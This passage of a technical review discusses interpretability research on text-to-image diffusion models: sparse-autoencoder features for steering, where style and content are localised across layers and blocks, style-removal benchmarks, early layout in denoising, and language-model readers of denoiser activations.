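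They then tested whether one feature is enough to make a requested change. For each feature, D-Scope collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture, and averages the vectors that a network for matching pictures with text produces for them. A user can search for "red dress", and D-Scope picks the feature whose average best matches the phrase. This direct search can pick a feature for dresses in general. A contrastive search instead subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress", which leaves mostly the colour. It gave larger changes on average than direct search with every autoencoder tested.

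The test covered 100 target concepts, such as a wooden table, in ten contexts each. Xu and colleagues added the chosen direction only inside the object's outline, at every denoising step. For comparison, they ran the generator on the source prompt and on a prompt that asked for the change, and used the full difference in activity between the two runs as the direction. The table shows how much better the object matched the request and how much the rest of the picture changed, both multiplied by 1,000. The single features come from the contrastive search.

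| Generator | Gain, full difference | Gain, single feature (average) | Gain, single feature (best autoencoder) | Change outside, full difference | Change outside, single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 147 | 153–176 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 60 | 47–56 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 219 | 230–255 |

On average, a single feature achieved 69% to 82% of the gain from the full difference. These figures somewhat overstate how well both methods work, because Xu and colleagues chose the best strength separately for each case. The result is still strong for one feature that D-Scope selected without using the target picture. In the SANA models, though, the single feature changed the rest of the picture slightly more than the full difference did. Greater strength didn't always help. In one example, doubling the strength of a feature for a red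 dress made the dress no redder by this measure but nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

The autoencoders for SANA-Sprint also worked in SANA, the slower model it was derived from. Similarly, the features from SDXL Turbo worked in Stable Diffusion XL. The models in each pair are closely related, so these results don't show that unrelated generators share features.

Yeung and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 3,840 features to describe mainly what each recorded step in Stable Diffusion 1.5 added that could not be predicted from the previous one. These features explained 31% of the variance in the additions, compared with 18% for an autoencoder trained on the raw activity. They explained less of the raw activity, 47% compared with 58%. The generator was the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the autoencoder had to reconstruct. The two designs worked about equally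 well for changing pictures. Yeung and colleagues say that the meaning and causal role of their features remain open questions.

### Would another run find the same features?

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, so training a second one might produce a different dictionary. Surkov and colleagues repeat an early claim, from work on language models, that separate training runs produce largely the same features. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features, though they differed just in their random starting weights.

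Image generators need a test of this kind. Yeung and colleagues trained only one autoencoder of each design. Xu and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, but these changed the pictures, not the autoencoders. If "tiger texture" reappeared in every training run and "indoor plants" in only one, researchers would have more reason to trust the first. Unstable features could still be useful for editing. For example, a dictionary with "apple" and one with "red" and "round" can both describe the red ball well, but at most one of them can match the parts that the generator uses.

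### Do simple methods steer as well?

Surkov and colleagues compared editing images through features with a simpler method. They used pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig, and generated both images from the same noise. In the feature method, they took the features that were much stronger for the pig than for the bunny and added them to the bunny's run. In the simpler method, they added all of the pig's activity and subtracted all of the bunny's.

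In every type of edit except deleting an object, eight of nine in all, the features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than the simple method did for the same amount of visible change. But Surkov and colleagues call the simple method "highly effective", and their results approached those of the simple method as they transferred more features. D-Scope's full difference, which is also simple, achieved a larger gain than the single features in all three generators.

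Simple methods therefore steer about as well as sparse features when researchers can generate an example of the result they want. Sparse features are convenient because someone can choose one from a list and adjust it alone, but this isn't evidence that the network itself divides its activity the same way.

### Does a nameable feature show that the model uses the concept?

A feature may activate on dresses and still have little effect on how the generator draws them. Xu and colleagues suggest this as one reason better-chosen features didn't consistently leave the rest of the picture unchanged. D-Scope selects a feature by the patches that activate it, but the feature's effect depends on how its direction affects later layers. Xu and colleagues cite similar work on language models by Arad and colleagues, who distinguish features that respond to a concept from those that make the model produce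 it.

As with the spectacles that Prakash and colleagues added to Simba, a stronger test is to remove the feature while the generator is using it. Surkov and colleagues came close with a prompt that asked for a film-like picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. Turning down different features removed a string of lights, the tents, or the people in the background. They changed each feature's contribution with

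h′ = h + β · s · f

where s is the feature's normal strength at that position. Setting β to −1 would remove the feature exactly, but these examples used −6, which subtracts six times the normal amount. The lights may have disappeared because the model needed the feature, or because the large push in the opposite direction worked against lights in general.

When Surkov and colleagues subtracted an object's features at its location, the object often reappeared somewhere else. The request for it was evidently still present in other parts of the network. Tracking it there would require linking features across layers. Surkov and colleagues suggest crosscoders as one way to do this, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for several layers.

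### A test of the linear hypothesis

Sparse autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that a network's activity is a sparse sum of many nearly perpendicular directions, each matching a concept that people understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers usually check the mathematical conditions but assume that the directions match human concepts.

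They tested that match in networks that analyse pictures, not in generators. They trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three vision networks, three collections of pictures and three types of autoencoder. For each feature they tested, a captioning model described small patches of the pictures that activated it most. A language model used the descriptions from half of these pictures to guess the concept they shared. It then used that guess to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each patch in the other half and in some random pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

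All the autoencoders reconstructed the activity well, with R² between 0.89 and 0.99, but their average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. The score had little relation to other measures of interpretability. Autoencoders with fewer active features tended to have directions further from right angles, contrary to what the hypothesis suggests.

This is a fair warning against using reconstruction or sparsity as a sign of meaning, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself. A vague caption can also cause a low score, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, and their check against human judgments used only 14 pictures and gave a correlation of 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The three types of autoencoder also differed in sparsity, with about half of the features active on a typical patch in one type, a fifth in another and less than 1% in the third. Comparisons across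 all 27 autoencoders may therefore mostly reflect differences between the three designs.

Researchers can address the weak match between features and human concepts by choosing the concepts in advance. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) listed concepts such as "blond hair" and "on horseback" and gave each its own block of ten numbers. Using about 1,500 prompts, they then trained a decoder to rebuild Stable Diffusion 3.5's text vectors for each prompt from the blocks for its concepts. Replacing the brown-hair block with the blond-hair block changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, including scenes for which no training prompt combined blond hair with blue eyes.

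The decoder had therefore learned parts that it could recombine. The generator had probably seen many blond people with blue eyes, so this does not test whether it can draw new combinations. Some edits also changed other parts of the picture. Since El Harzli and colleagues chose the concepts themselves, the result shows that the text vectors can be divided this way, but not that the generator divides them that way.

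Other researchers question whether single directions are the right unit to study. Bhalla and colleagues, cited by Chiaburu and colleagues, propose studying "concept manifolds", which are curves or surfaces along which a concept varies. The angle of a clock hand is a simple example because its values lie on a circle, and Güzelant and colleagues encoded them that way. If a generator also arranges angles in a circle, a sparse autoencoder might split the circle into separate features for "pointing up", "pointing right" and so on. Each feature could then have a sensible name even though the network represents a single continuous property.

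## Is a style stored apart from what is depicted?

In SDXL Turbo, a single feature put tiger stripes on a pirate's face, so a generator can change at least one surface pattern while leaving the object recognisable. An artistic style is harder to isolate because it affects the whole picture and has no agreed definition. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) lists colour, brushwork, composition and perspective among its components, and some of these depend on what the picture shows. A generator's training never specifies which aspects of a picture are style and which are content.

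An artist's name also adds the artist's typical subjects to the picture. When Ferrara and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the picture also contained a woman. When they asked for "a cow with Rembrandt style", the cow wore clothes. The denoiser learns what pictures captioned "Rembrandt" look like, including the clothed people as well as the dark backgrounds.

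### Where the style words act

Ferrara and colleagues combined 80 everyday objects with 50 styles, namely 23 artists and 27 movements, in four phrasings, which made 16,000 prompts. For each picture, they mapped the attention to the content word and to the style word, and kept the pixels above a threshold. They measured the overlap of the two regions, C and S, as

IoU = |C ∩ S| / |C ∪ S|

which is 0 for separate regions and 1 for identical ones. They subtracted this value from the average overlap between either word and the rest of the prompt. A positive difference means that the content and style words act in unusually separate places.

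The difference was positive on average. Among artists, it was highest for Dürer (0.35), much lower for van Gogh (0.12) and negative only for Rembrandt (−0.07). Among objects, it was 0.43 for giraffes and 0.03 for people.

Separate regions are doubtful evidence that the model distinguishes content from style, though Ferrara and colleagues interpret them that way. In a Cubist painting of a giraffe, the giraffe should be Cubist too, so the regions for the two terms should overlap on the animal. If "Analytical Cubism" acts mainly on the background, the model may be treating the style as scenery. Attention is also a poor guide to influence, as the silenced heads in Qwen-Image showed. The carrot and the cow are more informative than the averages because the unwanted content is visible in the finished pictures.

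### Sorting paintings without labels

In 2023, Liu, Du and colleagues made an early attempt to separate style from content in *Unsupervised Compositional Concepts Discovery with Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a small set of unlabelled pictures and searched for a few new word vectors that could together account for all of them. The method added up the vectors' effects on the noise estimate, much as Doan and colleagues later did for pairs of digits, but with separate weights for each picture. The search adjusted the word vectors and these weights to reduce the usual denoising error, without changing the network.

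From 25 photographs of kitchens, the method found separate concepts for the lighting, the cooker and the kitchen island. The lighting result is promising because lighting, like style, affects a whole scene. The method was also tested on sets of object photographs, each containing five classes. A classifier confidently recognised one of the classes in 56% of the pictures generated from the discovered concepts. The best comparison method, which grouped the photographs first and then learned a word vector for each group, reached 51%.

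For art, Liu and colleagues used five paintings by Van Gogh, seven by Monet and five by Picasso. The concepts they show from Van Gogh and Monet include wheat fields, cafés and bedrooms, which are subjects as much as styles. With so few paintings, a painter's style and favourite subjects vary together, and nothing in the method favours separating them.

### Layers for content and layers for style

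Other researchers looked for the division inside the denoiser. The cross-attention layers of a U-Net normally all receive the same prompt. In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) gave one prompt to the coarse layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which work on a small grid, and another to the fine layers. When the coarse layers received "green lizard" and the fine layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard.

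They then tested 64 pairs of prompts such as "blue car, impressionism" and "red house, graffiti". Starting from the coarsest layer, they switched more and more layers from one prompt to the other, and used CLIP to measure which object, colour and style the picture matched. Switching the coarse layers was enough to change the object, while the colour changed only when the fine layers were switched too. Style fell in between, and Voynov and colleagues concluded that "every layer has some contribution towards it". The layers therefore separate objects from colours much better than from styles.

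B-LoRA, a later method for Stable Diffusion XL, trains small adapters in two groups of blocks, one for a picture's content and one for its style. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) built on this division but found it too coarse, because B-LoRA could not recover how the subject of a stylised picture would look without the style. Dividing the blocks more finely improved the details.

The layers don't always appear to have the same roles. Voynov and colleagues found that the coarse layers attend relatively more to words for objects than to words for style and texture. *StyleProtect* (2025) reports that the middle layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which are the coarse ones, respond more strongly to style words than to content words. It used artists' names as the style words, whereas Voynov and colleagues used descriptive terms. An artist's name also evokes the subjects the artist depicts, so it might well act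 partly like the name of an object.

### Tracing styles, objects, colours and actions

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the picture depends on a given layer. They used causal mediation analysis, which traces an effect through the parts between input and output. They added noise to the vector for a word such as "Van Gogh" so that Stable Diffusion no longer followed the prompt. Then they restored one layer's activity from a normal run and checked whether the picture followed the prompt again.

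In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the words in question, passed this test for styles, objects, colours and actions alike. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' later finding that masking attributes matters most in the first layer. In the U-Net, many layers passed, and which ones passed depended on the attribute. Its first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, colour or action, and the cross-attention layer in its middle block could restore only an action.

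Style and content can share a place in the text encoder and still be separate, since one vector can carry them in different directions. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no such shared place in Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd, and suggest that it arises only when a generator relies on a single CLIP encoder.

Another test in the 2024 experiments gave most of the U-Net's cross-attention layers the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gave a few neighbouring layers a version without the artist. If the style disappeared from the image, those few layers controlled it. The table lists the first layer in each controlling group, which has two to five layers. "Facts" are things like who a country's president is.

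| Generator | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The 2023 tracing had found little role for most cross-attention layers, but a layer can fail that test and still pass the prompt-replacement test. Restoring one layer works only if that layer can overcome the damaged text that still reaches all the others, whereas replacing the prompt in a few layers works if the others can't make up for the loss.

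### Controlling a style and having a concept of it

Three of the 70 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL control style, in the sense that the style disappears when they don't receive the artist's name. But the group that controls facts starts at the same layer, so these layers may handle detailed appearance in general, including both brushstrokes and a president's face. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, style and objects share a starting layer, and in DeepFloyd the location depends on the prompt. For example, who the British monarch is depends on layers starting at 6, while who the US president is depends on layers starting at 12, although both are facts about who holds an office.

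To have a concept of Van Gogh's style, a model would need to apply that style to any subject, including ones he never painted, without also adding his usual subjects, such as sunflowers. To have a concept of style in general, it would also need to treat Van Gogh, Cubism and watercolour alike in some way that sets them apart from cows and carrots. Finding the layer that controls style doesn't establish that a model has either concept, because it shows only where the prompt's words take effect.

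Kirchner's carrot suggests a more direct test. Researchers could withhold his name from the style layers and leave it in the others. If his style vanished but the woman stayed, those layers would be specific to style. If both vanished, the layers would also carry the subject matter associated with his name.

### Does the division survive in diffusion transformers?

A diffusion transformer doesn't have coarse and fine layers as a U-Net does, so the division could have disappeared with the older design. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SplitFlux*, looked for it in FLUX, a diffusion transformer with 57 blocks. They replaced the text vectors in some of the blocks with those from a second prompt and measured the percentage of pictures, out of 100 each time, that followed the second prompt.

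| Blocks that received the second prompt | Content changed | "Style" changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |

The prompts for "style" differed only in a colour word, so this apparently very clean division doesn't show how the network handles brushwork or Cubism. The experiment repeats the red lizard example in a newer network. Colour is a poor substitute for style, since Voynov and colleagues found that the two depend on different ranges of layers.

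Style and content were also less clearly separated when Yang and colleagues trained adapters to copy a picture's content without its style. Adding adapters in blocks 30 to 32 preserved the subject's identity better but also copied more of the style, so they had to restrict the adapters in blocks 30 and 31 to limit this.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, tested real styles, using the names of 1,108 artists. They ranked the blocks by how much a name contributes to the image patches. For one text token and one patch, the contribution is

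‖Σₕ aₕ · vₕ · W_O,ₕ‖

where aₕ is the patch's attention to the token in head h, vₕ is the token's value vector, and W_O,ₕ is the matrix that turns the head's result into an update of the patch. This is more informative than attention alone, because a head can attend strongly to a token and pass on very little. Zarei and colleagues then gave the highest-ranked blocks a prompt that said only "a painting" and checked whether the style disappeared.

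In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, changing the top four was enough for about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. Simple, abstract styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones, although this pattern comes from GPT-4o's assessment of lists of artists. Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α.

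So a few blocks can still control a style in transformers. But the number of blocks varies from artist to artist, which doesn't fit the idea that all styles are stored in one place. These results also don't show whether the blocks that matter for Picasso's style matter less for depicting animals or buildings.

In *FAIRFLOW*, a study of stereotypes, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that layers play uneven roles. They replaced the output of one layer at a time in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 with the same layer's output for another prompt. A few layers had most of the influence on the gender and race of the people in the pictures. According to Chen and colleagues, the early layers handle structure, the middle ones take up concepts from the text, and the late ones spread those concepts across the picture. This supports the idea that layers at different depths have different roles,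 but not that some handle style and others content.

Style and content could have separate directions within each layer even if they share every layer. Xu and colleagues found that single features from their sparse autoencoders can suppress a style in a diffusion transformer without changing the generator's weights. Such a feature is closer to a concept of a particular style than a whole layer is, because a researcher can remove it and leave the layer's other features alone. However, Xu and colleagues chose the features for this task, and a feature that suppresses a style may also represent some of the subjects usually shown in that style.

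Such leaks occur even in systems designed to prevent them. SCFlow produces one representation for the style of a picture and another for its content. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) reports that SCFlow's style representation for Sumi-e, a type of ink painting, still contained traces of objects. The method proposed in the paper left fewer traces.

### Removing a style

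If a model stores a style separately, we should be able to delete the style and keep everything else. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, built a test for this from photographs of 20 kinds of object. They converted every photograph into 60 styles, so every style covered the same subjects. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on these pictures, applied nine removal methods, and used a classifier to check which styles and objects the model could still draw. The table shows the average results for four of the methods.

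| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| EDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% | 86.7% | 94.0% | 48.5% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

Removing a style with UCE also ruined about half of the objects. SalUn and EDiff started from the same model and did much less damage to the objects, so much of UCE's damage must come from the method and isn't good evidence that styles and objects are inseparable. SalUn's results are good evidence that a style can be largely separate from objects, at least in a model whose latest training pictures showed every object in every style. Style and object may be harder to separate in Rembrandt's cows.

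Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove only one combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. ESD removed the combination in 91% of pictures, but the model then produced the style with other objects in only 5% of pictures and the object in other styles in only 15%. Unrelated prompts still worked 84% of the time. SalUn preserved the style and the object far better, but removed the combination in only 42% of pictures.

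This removal fails, but that is what we would expect if the model builds a Van Gogh dog from a style and an object, with no separate memory of the combination to delete. Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for ESD, which is that it learns from a single prompt and so gets little information about how far the removal should extend.

Some of the damage that removing a style does to related concepts seems to come from changing too much of the network. Zarei and colleagues retrained only five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to remove the styles of 30 artists. This removed the styles about as well as retraining the whole model and damaged related concepts less.

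Removal can also leave the style in the weights. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the altered models with prompts designed to bring back the deleted concepts, every method's removal rate fell below 60%. When they used the methods to delete six styles one after another, later deletions could bring earlier styles back.

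## Is the scene laid out before it can be seen?

A generator may divide its work over time as well as between layers, setting the layout in the first denoising steps and the style later. Researchers can't confirm this by looking at the unfinished pictures, because the early ones look like noise. But the denoiser's activity may already contain a description of the scene. If so, researchers should be able to decode it, and changing it should change the finished picture.

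### Outlines and depth in the early steps

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on ordinary pictures without depth information. They generated each picture from a different prompt, in 15 steps. One vision network outlined the main object in each finished picture, and another estimated how near each part of the scene was. After discarding unsuitable pictures, such as distorted ones, they had 246 for training probes and 371 for testing them.

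They trained separate linear probes for each step and for each of the 16 self-attention layers, in which image patches exchange information. At every position, the probe for the outline computes

d̂ = softmax(W · h)

where h is the activity at that position and W has one row of weights for "object" and one for "background". The same W applies at every position. Chen and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted region A and the actual region B with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 for a perfect match.

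| Source of the activity | Step | Outline (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights (best result) | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

By step 5, the probes found the outline almost as well as at the end. In one example, the object's shape was recognisable in the probe's output at step 2. The autoencoder's activity, which depends only on the latent, contained little of this information at step 5. The vision network that detects outlines also failed on pictures decoded at the early steps, and the one that estimates depth failed until step 11.

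To test whether the denoiser uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted each outline by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions, in pictures 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activity until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, then let the denoiser continue. They kept the probe's weights, the prompt and the starting noise the same. Over 1,855 attempts, the median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69 for the object in the new picture, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original. Changes made in later steps could not move the object effectively.

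Random damage to the activity could spoil a picture, but it would rarely move the object to a chosen place, so this result is good evidence that the denoiser uses the early outline. A similar shift of the depth map reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63, but shifting a whole depth map also shifts the layout, so this second result is weaker evidence about depth itself. In a few other examples, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and moved it further away. Some of the pictures became blurred in a way that suggested distance. The object also shrank in one picture, but they had made it smaller in the depth map.

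Linear probes can also detect details that a prompt leaves open. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated images of people from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label their gender, age and race. Probes generally distinguished these attributes better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, where the text enters. This makes sense because the text doesn't specify these details.

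Zaleska and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the activity in two to four self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, starting at the step where the probes were clearly more accurate than chance. This reduced the distance from the desired gender balance from 0.564 to 0.087. If the goal was an even split, the balance went from about 90/10 to about 56/44.

### Layout first, style later?

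Chen and colleagues chose in advance to look for outlines and depth. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for a wider range of concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps, and for three blocks in or near the U-Net's bottleneck.

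To name the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used vision networks to outline and label the objects in them. A feature received an object's label if it was active in roughly the same region, with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. For a new picture, they could then take a noun from the prompt, such as "church", and mark the positions where the active features had labels with similar meanings.

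On 5,000 new prompts, the regions predicted from the bottleneck at the first step had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share about 41% of their area. The prediction is rough, and a guess that always marked the middle of the picture would also overlap with many objects. Still, the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture showed nothing recognisable at this step. The predictions improved until about the middle of denoising and then levelled off.

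Tinaz and colleagues also tried to change the pictures at each stage. To confine a bee, book or dog to one quarter of the picture, they added the object's features inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single feature, such as one for a cartoon look, at every position.

| Stage of the change | Confining an object to one quarter | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
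| Early | The object moves there | The layout changes, but the style doesn't appear |
| Middle | The layout stays, with some distortion | The style changes and the layout stays |
| Final | Only minor details change | Only minor textures change |

In one middle-stage example, the aim was to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, and a teacup in the top left turned into a book.

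The layout results agree with those of Chen and colleagues, but they are examples, not success rates. The style results are less certain. Features from separate autoencoders don't correspond automatically, so Tinaz and colleagues matched them across stages by how similar their object labels were. An early feature matched to the cartoon feature this way may have little to do with cartoons. The U-Net's skip connections also carry information past the bottleneck, where Tinaz and colleagues made their changes, so a failed change doesn't prove that the layout was already fixed.

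Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, tested timing by changing the prompt partway through generation instead of altering activity directly. For example, they switched from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person", then had a vision-language model check whether the person in the finished image was old. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context in five generators, with 100 different starting grids.

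Style, colour, weather, season and time of day had to enter the prompt early. Age and gender could usually wait until around the middle, and accessories could wait longest. In Stable Diffusion XL, accessories appeared half the time when they were added to the prompt with 41% of the steps left. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, they had to be added earlier, with 53% left. The limit also depended on the scene, and a baby could be added later to a picture of a playground than to a picture of a bus stop.

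Style therefore had to be specified early in this test, whereas Tinaz and colleagues could change it in the middle stage. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Adding a feature at every position may affect the image more strongly than changing a word, and the middle-stage style changes were mostly local, such as smoother lines or a sandy texture. A new prompt may also stop working before the network has settled the property.

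### Putting questions to the activity

Researchers have to train a new probe for each property and name a sparse autoencoder's features. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, November 2026) describes a more flexible method. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about a picture by reading the denoiser's activations while the denoiser was still generating it. Their activation reader adapts a method that other researchers had developed for reading language models.

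The generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer, which drew 512 × 512 pixel pictures in 28 steps. The activity after one of its blocks is a 32 × 32 grid of image tokens, with 1,536 numbers per token. A small convolutional network, G, reduces the grid to 8 × 8 and turns each of the 64 cells into a vector of the size used by the language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The language model's input contains 64 placeholder tokens, followed by the question. The vectors from G replace the placeholders' own vectors, with their length adjusted to match:

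vᵢ = ‖p‖ · G(H)ᵢ / ‖G(H)ᵢ‖

where H is the denoiser's activity and p is the vector of a placeholder. The language model processes these vectors like words and then writes its answer. Training adjusts G and small adapters in the language model to make the correct answer more likely. The generator's weights stay the same.

For the training data, Yamamoto and colleagues generated one picture from each of 500,000 prompts. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote two questions per picture about details in the prompt and three about details the prompt left open, about 2.5 million questions in all. For example, the prompt "capital letter a" led to a question about the letter's colour, which was dark green in the picture. GPT-5.6 Luna also tried to answer the more specific questions without seeing the prompt or picture, and the researchers replaced questions whose answers were easy to guess.

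They trained separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21, using activity from three of the 24 blocks. In Stable Diffusion 3's mixing formula, the weight of the noise falls from 0.913 at step 6 to 0.765 at step 13 and 0.465 at step 21.

The test used 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions of each kind. In one control, the reader received no activity. In another, the researchers shuffled the activity, so that the reader usually received activity from the wrong picture. They also gave the questions to a vision-language model, along with the denoiser's current estimate of the clean picture. In the notation of the mixing formula, this estimate is

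x̂₀ = (zₜ − t · ε̂) / (1 − t)

and it is a fairer comparison than the noisy latent that Chen and colleagues decoded. The table shows the accuracy at step 6, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Source of the answers | Details in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reader without activity | 12% | 36% |
| Reader with shuffled activity | 22% | 38% |
| Vision-language model with the estimated picture | 24% | 44% |
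| Reader with the correct activity | 55% | 67% |

The 38% score with shuffled activity is what one can get on the open details by guessing what is typical. The correct activity adds 29 percentage points, so the activity at step 6 clearly contains information about the particular picture. A second AI judge agreed on more than 90% of the reader's answers, but no people checked them.

The reader's lead over the vision-language model is harder to interpret. The reader was trained on about 2.5 million questions about unfinished pictures, while the vision-language model had no special training on blurred estimates and may have missed details that were present in them. Training the vision-language model on the same questions would make the comparison fairer.

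### What can be read early

The reader's accuracy stayed about the same from step 6 to step 21 for details in the prompt, but tended to rise for details the prompt left open. Yamamoto and colleagues divided these questions into 12 categories and compared the gains.

Accuracy rose little for lighting, viewpoint, and the presence and arrangement of objects, which suggests much of this information was readable by step 6. It rose considerably for textures, colours, clothing, hair and the exact type of object. Most of the gain for colour and material came between steps 6 and 13, while most of the gain for the number of objects came between steps 13 and 21.

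The early result for arrangement fits what Chen et al. and Tinaz et al. found in U-Nets, so it doesn't seem to depend on one design or one way of reading activity. The result for presence is less convincing. Most of those questions have yes-or-no answers, so accuracy may have been high from the start because guessing was easy. The breakdown by category gives only the reader's accuracy, without the shuffled control needed to check this.

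Colour is the most puzzling category. Sammani and colleagues found that a colour had to enter the prompt early, but the reader identified colours much better after step 6. One explanation is that the early activity contains the colour in a form that the reader can't extract. Another is that the prompt loses its influence before the network settles the colour, which would fit signs that the denoiser relies less on the text as the picture takes shape. The tests also differed in that Sammani and colleagues requested a particular colour for a table, whereas the reader had to identify colours that the prompt left open.

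### Steering through the reader

Like a probe, a reader could rely on activity that has no effect on the picture. In that case, changing the generator to produce a different answer from the reader should not produce the corresponding picture. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training small adapters in the generator. To get pencil sketches, for example, they trained the adapters until the reader answered "Pencil" instead of "Photography" at step 6 when asked about the medium. For each question, the training minimised

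log(1 + e^(−(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)))

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-likelihoods per token of the desired and undesired answers. A second term kept the answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the originals.

They tested four artistic styles, sepia tones, a plain composition, evening sunlight and rain. For comparison, they trained Concept Sliders for the same attributes and repeated their own training with the vision-language model in place of the reader. A stronger change is more likely to succeed but alters more of the picture, so they compared the methods at equal limits on the average amount of change. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the requested attribute.

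| Limit on the change | Vision-language model | Concept Sliders | Activation reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 17% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 57% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 76% | 81% |

At the strictest limit, the reader gave the best results for seven of the eight attributes. Concept Sliders did better on plain compositions, 44% to 31%. At the middle limit, Concept Sliders also turned every test picture into a watercolour, while the reader did so for 91%.

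The choice of strengths may partly explain the large advantage at the strictest limit. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for the reader's adapters, starting at half the training strength, but only four for the sliders, starting at the full training strength. A weaker slider might have stayed within the limit and still succeeded. They also used the same 32 prompts per attribute to choose the best strengths and to compute the final scores.

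Even so, the reader's answers are clearly connected to what the generator draws. The reader's success with styles doesn't contradict the early-stage failures that Tinaz and colleagues reported, because the trained adapters stayed active in all 28 steps and could have changed the style later.

In another experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues used the reader to rank 1,375 parts of the denoiser, such as attention heads, by their effect on an attribute. They generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in that attribute, and replaced the outputs of the top-ranked parts in one run with those from the other. Replacing four parts changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for parts ranked with the vision-language model and 8% for random parts. With 32 parts, the rates were 86%, 60% and 13%. So the activity the reader uses must depend on parts of the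 denoiser that affect the picture.

### What a correct answer proves

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two activation readers for language models on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better one scored 64% when reading the activity of Llama 3. But Llama 3 also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question, so a correct answer didn't require information found only in the activity. When a reader had learned facts in training that the examined model had not, its answers tended to come from those facts.

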